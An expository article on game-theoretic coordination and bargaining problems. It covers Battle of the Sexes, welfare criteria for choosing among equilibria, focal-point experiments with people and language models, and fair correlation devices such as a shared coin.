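# Coordination, Bargaining and Symmetric Games: When the Choice of Equilibrium Matters

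## Games with several equilibria and the rules for choosing among them

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a coordination problem, there are several good joint outcomes, and the players reach one only if they all aim for it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station can meet at any exit, as long as both go to the same one. The problem is harder when the players prefer different outcomes, as when two companies would both profit from a common technical standard but each prefers its own. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem.

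A rule might help the companies choose. They could take the standard with the largest total profit, or the one that is better for whichever company does worse. But such rules can select different standards, and then the companies disagree about which rule to use. Whether a rule settles the choice depends on the kind of game.

### Three payoff tables

Three small games show the differences. In each, two players choose at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to go to a Bach concert (B) or a Stravinsky concert (S). Player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

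| Pure Coordination | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Battle of the Sexes | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

| Asymmetric Battle of the Sexes | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues compared these three games in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), which studies AI systems that different owners train separately and then put to work together. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced Battle of the Sexes in 1957 with a couple who must choose between a prize fight and a ballet. The version with concerts and the alternative name Bach or Stravinsky came later.

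A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) derives these numbers from a person's preferences over gambles, so that a gamble's payoff is the average of its outcomes' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For player 1 in the asymmetric game, an even chance of 4 or 0 is therefore as good as a certain 2. The numbers have no natural unit, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten does not change the preferences they describe.

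In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best one given what the others do (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*), so no player gains by changing only their own. In Pure Coordination, both players at Bach is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone to Stravinsky falls from 1 to 0. Both at Stravinsky is another. The same two matches are equilibria in the other tables too, even where a player dislikes the result. In Battle of the Sexes, Player 2 would rather have both players at Stravinsky than both at Bach, but would get 0 instead of 2 by switching alone.

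Players may also use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, independently of each other. In Battle of the Sexes, suppose player 1 goes to Bach with probability 3/5 and player 2 with probability 2/5. Player 1 then expects 3 × 2/5 = 6/5 from Bach and 2 × 3/5 = 6/5 from Stravinsky, and so has no reason to change. The same is true of player 2, so this is a third equilibrium. The players meet with probability only 12/25, and each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 that either would get if they always met at the concert that player likes less. Mixed strategies are still essential to the theory because Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used them to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium.

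An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the asymmetric game, both (4, 1) and (2, 2) are Pareto-optimal, because moving from either to the other makes one player worse off. A mismatch is not, since both players prefer either match. Its payoffs, (0, 0), are the disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to reach any of the good equilibria. The convention of setting this point at zero goes back to Nash's 1950 paper, and theorists still follow it. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), for example, uses it for bargaining among any number of players.

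### What makes a game symmetric

A game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players swap places, with actions relabelled if necessary. Pure Coordination is symmetric without relabelling. In Battle of the Sexes, player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, so swapping the players changes the payoff table, but also swapping the names of the two concerts restores it. No relabelling makes the asymmetric version symmetric, because it has a cell with payoffs (4, 1) but none with (1, 4).

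The conclusion about the asymmetric game depends on taking the payoffs at face value. Doubling player 2's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences, but it makes the payoffs from the two matches (4, 2) and (2, 4), which mirror each other. In his 1950 paper, Nash counted a set of payoffs as symmetric if some choice of units makes it so, and by that standard the "asymmetric" game is symmetric. Calling it asymmetric requires assuming that a unit of payoff means the same for both players. That is a substantial assumption, and criteria that compare the players' payoffs directly need it.

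Stastny and colleagues define a two-player game as symmetric if, whenever the players can attain payoffs (a, b), they can also attain (b, a). This definition depends only on the attainable payoffs, so it is looser than requiring the game to stay the same when the players swap positions. For example, suppose that in Battle of the Sexes the players got (1, 0) if each went to their own favourite concert and (0, 1) if each went to the other's favourite. Every payoff pair would still have its mirror image, but the players' positions would differ, because player 1 would get something for holding out and player 2 would get nothing.

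Nash proved in his 1951 paper that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. Stastny and colleagues drew on this result when they wrote that symmetric games offer natural focal points, meaning equilibria that stand out to all players for some reason they can expect one another to notice. In Battle of the Sexes, however, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike is the mixed one, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. This equilibrium stands out, but it gives each player an expected payoff of only 1.2. To get both equal treatment and a good result, the players need a way to correlate their choices, such as a coin flip that both can see.

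### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of "coordination" tend to conflate three questions: whether the players must pick the same equilibrium, whether they care which one it is, and whether it matters what rule they use to choose it. These questions can have different answers in the same game.

In some games with several equilibria, the players don't need to choose the same one. Nash showed that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. He called this property interchangeability, and a game that lacks it unsolvable. All three concert games lack it, since combining player 1's strategy from the Bach equilibrium with player 2's from the Stravinsky equilibrium gives (0, 0). One of Nash's examples of an unsolvable game has matches that pay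 (1, 2) and (2, 1), much like Battle of the Sexes, but player 1 loses either 1 or 4 in a mismatch, depending on the action. He remarked that people in tests tended towards one of the two matches. That match exposed player 1 to the smaller loss, so caution may explain the tendency. Caution can't guide the choice in the concert games, where every mismatch pays the same.

In a pure coordination problem, there are several Pareto-optimal equilibria and every player is indifferent among them, as the friends in the station are among the exits. In a bargaining problem, the players rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, explains that a player who will settle on any equilibrium loses nothing by doing so in a pure coordination problem, but can be exploited in a bargaining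 problem by an opponent who insists on a favourite. The players in a bargaining problem still have a common interest in coordinating. In both versions of Battle of the Sexes, each player prefers even their less favoured match to a mismatch.

Players can care which equilibrium is chosen even when the choice of rule makes no difference. A selection criterion is a rule that picks one equilibrium, or one lottery over equilibria, out of several. A welfare function is a selection criterion that scores payoff pairs and picks the highest score, and it is impartial if its scores do not depend on which player is called player 1. Stastny and colleagues gave the example of a game whose two matches pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The players disagree, because player 2 prefers the match that pays 11. But an impartial welfare function must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1)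 for both players. Every impartial welfare function that gives a higher score when both players gain therefore picks (15, 10) over (1, 11). Player 2 can still hold out for 11, but cannot justify doing so with a welfare function of this kind.

### Four criteria

Four welfare functions dominate the literature on bargaining. In what follows, v₁ and v₂ are the payoffs an outcome gives the two players, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, so player 1 gains v₁ − d₁ by agreeing. The most player 1 could get from any agreement that leaves player 2 no worse off than disagreement is m₁, and m₂ is the corresponding maximum for player 2.

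| Criterion | What it picks | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum | maximise v₁ + v₂ |
| Egalitarian | the largest minimum gain | maximise the smaller of v₁ − d₁ and v₂ − d₂ |
| Nash | the largest product of gains | maximise (v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the largest gains in proportion to each player's best possible gain | (v₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (v₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂), as large as possible |

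In the three concert games, d₁ and d₂ are zero, so the gains equal the payoffs. The best possible payoffs m₁ and m₂ are 1 and 1 in Pure Coordination, 3 and 3 in Battle of the Sexes, and 4 and 2 in the asymmetric version.

The utilitarian criterion counts a unit of benefit the same whoever receives it. The idea is much older than game theory, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding benefits up, a step that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took for granted. The egalitarian criterion gives priority to the player who gains least. Ehud Kalai proposed it as a bargaining rule in 1977, according to Kıbrıs's 2008 survey, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Under Nash's criterion, from the 1950 paper, doubling one player's gain exactly makes up for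 halving the other's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion gives each player the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived it from four axioms that differ from Nash's, and Kıbrıs credits Raiffa with an earlier version in 1953.

Kıbrıs explains that Nash meant his formula to describe what rational bargainers will agree on, whereas other theorists treat such formulas as advice of the sort an arbitrator might give. The advisory reading is the relevant one for players looking for a principle to follow.

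All four criteria are impartial, but they use different information. The utilitarian sum ignores the disagreement point, so Kıbrıs notes that it can favour an outcome that leaves one player worse off than no agreement. That cannot happen in the concert games, where both players gain from every match. The sum can also be equal for several outcomes, which leaves the choice among them open. The utilitarian sum and the egalitarian minimum both compare one player's units with the other's, whereas the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions select the same outcome whatever the units.

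The choice also depends on whether the players can agree on a lottery over the two matches. If they can, every weighted average of the two payoff pairs becomes available, and the criteria can rank those averages along with the matches. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple tosses a coin to decide between the park and the movies, and each values the toss at the average of the two outings. Lotteries are close to essential for the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, because with only two payoff pairs, there may be none that gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain. One must then decide how to measure the shortfall. Stastny and colleagues minimize the distance from the right proportion, while Kıbrıs maximizes the smaller of the two players' fractions. The two versions agree when lotteries are allowed, but they can differ when the players must take one match or the other.

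### The three-way comparison

Stastny and colleagues used these ideas to compare the three kinds of game in the tables. They argued that players do not need welfare functions at all in pure coordination problems. In symmetric bargaining problems, players need a way to choose, but it does not matter which welfare function a player adopts because the functions "all point to the same equilibria". In asymmetric bargaining problems, welfare functions can still rule out unreasonable equilibria, such as the one with payoffs (1, 11), but several reasonable ones may remain, each supported by a respectable principle. Players may then use different impartial criteria and so aim for different equilibria, which Stastny and colleagues called normative disagreement. They presented the argument at two workshops of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a large annual machine learning meeting, as a reason to concentrate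 research on the asymmetric case.

The claim about symmetric games is the broadest of these, since it covers every impartial welfare function and not only the four in common use. Stastny and colleagues made it on the condition that players can base their actions on a shared signal, such as a coin that both can see. Without one, the only equilibria in Battle of the Sexes are the two lopsided matches and the mixed equilibrium, which has an expected payoff of 1.2. The claim also concerns what the criteria recommend, not what players manage to do. Stastny and colleagues expected that LOLA, a learning method in which each system takes account of how its opponent learns, would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric game unless modified.

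## Pure coordination: any equilibrium will do if both players pick the same one

Suppose two friends have lost each other in a railway station with ten exits, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at any exit gives a utilitarian sum of 2, a smallest gain of 1 and a Nash product of 1, and each friend gets their best possible gain. The four criteria therefore rank all the exits equally, as would any other welfare function, because the payoffs are (1, 1) at every exit. A lottery over which exit they meet at also gives (1, 1). The friends already want to meet, but they need a way to choose the same exit.

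Choosing at random works badly. If each friend independently picks one of n options with equal probability, they meet with probability 1/n, which is one time in ten at the station and one time in two at the concerts. Neither friend can improve on this alone, because any option has a 1/n chance of matching a random choice. Equal mixing is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Almost any shared habit does better than choosing every option with equal probability. When the members of a population choose option i with probability pᵢ, two of them match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ², which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. If half of all travellers head for the main exit and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, two travellers meet about 28% of the time.

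### When two options are indistinguishable

Game theorists nevertheless have a principled reason to take equal mixing seriously. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required a theory of rational play to be invariant to relabelling, meaning that renaming the players or actions changes only the names in the solution. Suppose the two concerts in Pure Coordination trade names. The payoff table stays the same, so the theory must select the same equilibrium as before. But if it selected Bach for both players, the renaming turns that into Stravinsky for both. Only an equilibrium that gives the two concerts equal probability avoids this contradiction, and in it the players meet half the time.

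Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, developed the idea with a story about consultants. Two people are about to play a game that is new to both, and each asks a different game theorist for advice. Each consultant writes the game down, but she lists the actions in an arbitrary order and will probably call her own client player 1. The advice "choose A" is useless if the other consultant's A is a different object. So the advice must be a Nash equilibrium, give equal probability to actions that the consultants can't tell apart, and treat players alike if the consultants can't tell them apart. If there are four identical objects and both players get $12 for matching on any of them, the only advice that qualifies is to pick each object with probability 1/4.

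If one object pays x dollars instead of $12, the consultants can identify it, because no other object pays x. Three pieces of advice then meet the conditions. Both players can choose the odd object and get x for certain. They can choose among the other three with equal probability, in which case they match a third of the time and get $4 on average. Or they can mix over all four, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent, which always pays less than either alternative. If x is 5, the players do best to choose the odd object, even though matching on any other would pay more than twice as much, because it is the only object on which they can be sure of matching.

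A label can identify an option without changing any payoff. With three boxes of equal value, two white and one black, players who follow the rule "take the odd one out" always match on the black box, even if they have never seen such boxes before. Players who choose at random between the white boxes match half the time. The rule fails if there is only one white box and one black one, because each colour appears once and swapping the colours leaves the description unchanged. The players could still match if both knew that black ranks above white, and knew that the other knew it, just as many people rank heads above tails. A ranking would help less with two white boxes and two black ones, because both players would choose a black box but would still have to guess which.

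Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics refined an earlier definition of indistinguishable actions by Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, who in 1990 studied how players can use the history of a repeated game to coordinate. That definition compares actions two at a time, which is enough when all matches give the same payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, however, swapping the concerts leaves the payoff table unchanged only if the players are swapped too, so we need to know which players are alike to tell which actions are. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics therefore looked for symmetries of the whole game at once.

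More detailed labels let the players distinguish more actions, so more pieces of advice meet the conditions. To choose among them, the players need another shared rule, such as following the advice that is best for everyone. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics call such a rule a meta-norm. They assume that the players share one but don't explain where it comes from, so their theory determines what a label makes possible but not whether people will use the label.

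### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people constantly use such clues to find what he called focal points. The clue may be a name, a colour or a position. Game theorists call any such feature a label if it has no effect on the payoffs. An option is salient if it stands out.

It is less clear why salience should give a rational player a reason to act. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015), a lecture on how people understand one another, summarizes an objection that the philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised in 1989. Suppose one exit stands out to both friends, and both know this. Each should go there only if the other will, but the other is in the same position, so neither ever gets a reason to go. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict. People do not reason without limit, and it makes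 sense to account for that when predicting what they will do.

Theorists have two main accounts of how people escape the regress. In cognitive hierarchy theories, some people pick whatever comes to mind, others choose what they expect those people to pick, and so on. In theories of team reasoning, players look for a rule that would benefit them all if they all followed it, and then follow it. The two accounts often lead to the same choice, but not with the three boxes if white is the first colour that comes to mind. A player who guesses what others will pick may then choose a white box, while a team reasoner takes the black one.

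Precedent can also make an option stand out. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed conventions as regularities in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem. Each person conforms because they expect the others to, although a different regularity would have worked just as well. Driving on the left is an example. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces many of the key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Conventions answer Gilbert's objection better than salience alone, since past behaviour is evidence of what others will do.

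But a convention helps only if the new case clearly resembles the old ones. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine a couple who always meet at the main entrance when they lose each other in a shopping centre, and who then get separated in a centre with two main entrances.

### How well people match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people change their choices in order to match. They asked one group to name any flower, year or colour they wished. They asked another group the same questions, but told each member to try to give the same answer as a random, anonymous partner. The table uses the shares that Geurts reports for the most common matching answers. The last column squares the share in the matching group to give the approximate chance that two of its members both chose that answer.

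| Question | Most common matching answer | Share when answering freely | Share when trying to match | Chance that two people trying to match both give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% | 44% |
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% | 37% |
| Any colour | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% | 35% |

There are so many possible answers that people choosing at random would almost never match. People who answered freely matched more often than that on flowers and colours, just because many of them like the same ones. When asked for a year, most people who were trying to match chose 1990, presumably because it was the current year. They weren't reporting a favourite, or even guessing at other people's favourites, since hardly anyone who answered freely wrote 1990, and the most popular year, 1971, had only 8% of the answers.

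When naming a colour, people chose blue slightly more often than red if they answered freely, but chose red far more often if they were trying to match. Someone who expected a partner to name a favourite colour should have leaned towards blue, so this fits team reasoning a little better than it fits the simplest cognitive hierarchy. But the gap in the free answers was under six percentage points, and participants could easily have misjudged it.

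Later work is less encouraging. Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested the odd-one-out rule directly in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024). Students at the University of California, San Diego received cards naming two American presidents and one Chinese city, and both members of a pair won $5 if they chose the same card. Everyone shuffled the cards first so that no one could rely on their order. Some of the names were famous and others were not. A separate group tried to pick the card that differed from the others.

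| Cards | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city when looking for the odd one | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 34% |

The matching rate is the chance that two randomly drawn participants chose the same card, and random choice would give 33%. Participants did well above 33% when the presidents were obscure, but not when they were Lincoln and Washington. They could still see that the city was different, since at least 80% picked it when told to look for the odd one, but they didn't use that fact to coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich concluded that famous options lead people to guess what others will find prominent instead of looking for a rule that would work for everyone. They found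 the same pattern with photographs of one man and three women. When all four people were unknown, 57% of participants chose the man, but when all four were celebrities, only 35% did.

Experience helped players coordinate, but only on options they had already seen. In another experiment, players spent seven rounds trying to match a new partner each time on one of Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. After each round, they learned how their whole group had chosen. The median matching rate rose from 37% to 85%. Most groups converged on whichever name had started out ahead, and the share choosing Driver, the odd one out, fell from 22% to 13%. The groups had in effect created a local convention. Groups that saw three new options in every round did not improve.

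People do sometimes use the odd one out among prominent options. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues reported in 2010 that 44% of Dutch participants chose Mannheim when trying to match on one of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, although only 17% named it when guessing what another person had freely picked. English participants with a similar list, in which Calais was the odd one out, favored Paris. Each group's method worked tolerably well, but a Dutch participant paired with an English one would often have failed to match. The test by Gneezy and Rottenstreich is stricter because it compares people's success with how well they could have done with the same options.

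People also pass over an odd option with lower payoffs. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe experiments by Marco Faillo and colleagues in which two players could match on payoffs of (10, 9), (9, 10) or (8, 7). The first two mirror each other, and players who randomize between them would get less than 5 points each on average. The third gives both players more than that because, like the odd object worth $5, it is unique and so they can both pick it. Participants rarely chose it.

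### Labels when the players want different things

In all but the last of these experiments, the players didn't care where they matched. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tests whether labels still help players coordinate when they do care. In one game, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student would each go either to the Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street, and would receive $100 each if they chose the same building. In the version with unequal payoffs, matching at the Sears Tower would give player 1 $100 and player 2 $110, and matching at the AT&T Building would give the reverse. In a second game, played for real money, players chose between X and Y. A match paid $5 each in the symmetric version. In an asymmetric version, it paid one player $5 and the other $6, and the letter determined who got more.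 The instructions are in a web appendix.

The versions with unequal payoffs are small cases of Battle of the Sexes, and the criteria still rank the two matches equally. With payoffs of $5 and $6, both letters give a sum of 11, a minimum of 5 and a product of 30. A label that broke the tie between equal payoffs could in principle have broken this tie too.

With equal payoffs, a large majority chose X. With $5 and $6, most people in each role chose the letter that would pay them more. With $5 and $5.10, a difference of only ten cents, most people in each role chose the letter that would pay them less. In both unequal cases, most player 1s chose one letter and most player 2s chose the other. If a share p of player 1s and a share q of player 2s choose X, a random pair matches with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). When one share is above 1/2 and the other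 is below it, the last term is negative, so pairs match less than half the time, which is worse than if each player had tossed a coin.

Crawford and colleagues suggested that some players follow "level-k" thinking, a form of cognitive hierarchy in which each player responds to a simple guess about the other. A player who expects the other to go for the larger payoff does best to give way. If both players reason like that, each chooses the other's favourite, and they again fail to coordinate.

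The games with unequal payoffs differ from pure coordination in two ways, which the 2008 experiments could not separate. The players prefer different matches, and in any match one of them gets more than the other. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) studies a game with only the second feature. A couple have agreed to meet for pizza in a town with two pizzerias, and can't call each other. The pizzerias are equally good, but she enjoys pizza more than he does, so she gets more than he does wherever they meet. Neither cares which restaurant it is, so by the definition used here this is a pure coordination problem. If a match is worth 13 to her and 8 to him, the payoffs at either restaurant have a sum of 21, a minimum of 8 and a product of 104.

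The experiment used 200 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student saw a board with two discs and claimed one or more of them without knowing what the other player would claim. If the claims did not overlap, each player got the value of the discs they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. In Battle of the Sexes, one disc was worth more to both players, so they had to settle who would take it. In the Pizza Night game, the two discs were interchangeable, but both were worth more to one player than to the other. In some rounds each player had one disc near their own side of the board, which suggested that each should take the closer disc. In others, the only difference in position was that one disc was on the left and the other on the right. Isoni and colleagues then worked out how often each participant would have agreed with their possible partners.

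| Game | Discs near and far | Discs left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination with equal payoffs | 80% | 46% |
| Pizza Night | 73% | 44% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 51% | 38% |

Conflict of interest accounted for most of the fall in matching. The matching rate fell by 7 percentage points from equal payoffs to the Pizza Night game, and by another 22 from the Pizza Night game to Battle of the Sexes. The 7-point drop is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 14.1 points. The size of the inequality also made little difference. Even when one player would get £17 and the other £4, about nine in ten of those who claimed a single disc in the Pizza Night game took the closer one.

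Battle of the Sexes with left and right discs reproduced the reversal from 2008. Among players who claimed one disc, only 21% took the better one when the discs were worth £10 and £11, but 73% did when they were worth £4 and £17. Two players agree only if exactly one of them takes the better disc. If each takes it with probability h, they agree with probability 2h(1 − h), which is at most one half. Players could agree more often by each claiming the closer disc, since that rule assigns the discs to different people, but they followed it much less often than in the other games.

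This supports separating pure coordination from bargaining by whether the players rank the matches differently. It barely matters if one player earns more than the other, as long as each is indifferent between the matches. Labels become unreliable once their rankings differ, even in a symmetric game where every common criterion treats the matches as equal.

### Language models

Software agents that run on language models may also have to coordinate without communicating, which researchers call tacit coordination. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than twenty models on the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a list of possible answers. The models, like the people, either picked an answer freely, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried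 to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The main comparison used seven models from 2024 and 2025 whose weights anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss.

Aharon and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the chance that two randomly drawn answers agree by the number of options. Random choice would therefore score 1, and the highest possible score with five options is 5. The table gives the average scores, pooling the models in each family.

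| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched about as well as people, or better. When people picked freely, they chose almost at random, and their score rose by about 0.7 in Amsterdam and 1.0 in Nottingham when they tried to match. The models already scored high when they picked freely, and their scores rose by less than 0.3. Most of the models' success seems to come from having similar habits rather than thinking about the partner.

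Similar habits help less when the partner is a different kind of system. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models still kept up with people in Amsterdam, but people were clearly ahead in Nottingham. They also write that people beat each family in Nottingham, but their figures for Llama don't fit this claim. The comparison within families is therefore less settled than the mixed-group comparison.

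Mixing people with a model lowered the score more. When half the answers came from people and half from the larger GPT-oss model, the score for trying to match was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone.

Individual questions show why. When players had to match on a prize from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly worse than when they picked freely. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, a property few people would notice. From a list of four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. That rule would work if both partners saw the options in the same order, but it fails when the order is random.

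Aharon and colleagues varied how long the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. The prompt that helped most told the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam and had a human partner from the same city. With that prompt, Qwen's matching score in Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80, and the loss from mixing GPT-oss with people fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The effect is specific to those populations, so a prompt about Nottingham would presumably help little with a partner from Osaka.

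Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with a conflict of interest, similar to the one with discs on a board. For each disc, both players name who should get it. If they name the same player, that player gets the disc's value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers matched the models against choices students had made in an earlier experiment. On average, the larger GPT-oss model earned 28.5 points and its human opponents earned 32.0, whereas two people playing each other earned 23.8 and 27.6.

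The model's results were closest to those of a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. So two players can use a label to settle a conflict of interest if both defer to it. The smaller GPT-oss model scored as well, with 28.5 points, but its opponents scored only 18.8.

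## Fair correlation devices: how a shared coin solves a conflict

When the players in Battle of the Sexes choose independently, they can have equal treatment or a good result, but not both. If they instead watch the same coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always meet, and each gets their favourite concert half the time. Each player's expected payoff is then (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, compared with 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium.

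The coin is a correlation device, a source of signals that the players see before they act and can base their actions on. It is fair because its probabilities treat the players alike. The toss doesn't change any payoffs, and it helps only because both players react to it in the same way and expect each other to do so.

### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974 and returned to it in 1987. Roger Myerson later described it in terms of a mediator, who draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own action. Players are free to ignore this recommendation, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow it when the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so each player's recommendation reveals nothing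 about the other's. Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy report in *Learning Correlated Equilibria* that Myerson once remarked that intelligent life on most other planets would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium.

Write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends action a to player 1 and action b to player 2, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. Player 1 is willing to follow recommendation a if, for every alternative action c,

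Σ p(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(c, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions b. Each bracket is what player 1 gains by obeying instead of switching to c when player 2 plays b. The weights p(a, b) reflect how likely each b is once player 1 has heard a. Player 2 faces conditions of the same form. Together they are the obedience conditions.

*Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2017) uses a Battle of the Sexes with higher stakes. If both players choose X, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 3. If both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, both get nothing. This game has four obedience conditions.

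| Recommendation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Player 1 hears X | 9 × p(X, X) ≥ 3 × p(X, Y) |
| Player 1 hears Y | 3 × p(Y, Y) ≥ 9 × p(Y, X) |
| Player 2 hears X | 3 × p(X, X) ≥ 9 × p(Y, X) |
| Player 2 hears Y | 9 × p(Y, Y) ≥ 3 × p(X, Y) |

A fair coin sets p(X, X) and p(Y, Y) to 1/2 and never recommends a mismatch. The right-hand sides of the incentive conditions are then all zero and the left-hand sides are 4.5 or 1.5, so every condition holds strictly. Each player's expected payoff is (9 + 3)/2 = 6.

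In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses X with probability 3/4 and player 2 with probability 1/4. They match with probability only 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 2.25. All four obedience conditions hold with equality, because a player who mixes must be indifferent between their actions.

The conditions also hold for a loaded coin. If it recommends X with probability q and Y otherwise, player 1 expects 3 + 6q and player 2 expects 9 − 6q, and both players do best to follow it for any q. Correlation therefore adds equilibria to a game that already had several. The players still need a reason to choose the fair coin over a loaded one, and equal treatment is an obvious candidate.

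### Why nobody has to enforce the toss

The coin gives the players equal prospects before it lands but unequal payoffs afterwards. If it lands on X, player 2 gets 3 and might want to toss again. But going to Y alone would give player 2 nothing, not 9, because player 1 is at X. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) makes the same point about a coin toss in a related game. Both outcomes the coin can select are strict Nash equilibria, so even after seeing the toss, each player strictly prefers to honour the agreement as long as they believe the other will.

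That belief matters, because both players ignoring the coin is also an equilibrium. If player 1 intends to go to X whatever happens, player 2 does best to go there too. The toss settles the conflict only if the players expect it to. Traffic lights work the same way, as Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) note in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*. A driver at a red light has reason to stop even with no police in sight, because the driver on the other road has a green light and will go.

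A coin cannot do the same for cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The obedience condition for a player who hears "cooperate" is

p(C, C) × (3 − 5) + p(C, D) × (0 − 1) ≥ 0.

Both brackets are negative, so the condition holds only if both probabilities are zero. So no correlated equilibrium recommends cooperation. A coin toss to decide who defects and who cooperates also fails, because the player told to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting.

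In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a looser concept, now called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players can bind themselves before the draw. Each player decides whether to accept whatever the device selects, and the distribution qualifies if accepting is at least as good as any fixed action, given that the other player accepts. This still doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better to defect whatever the other does. It does help in some other games, because players can commit to a lottery even if one of them would refuse some of its results afterwards.

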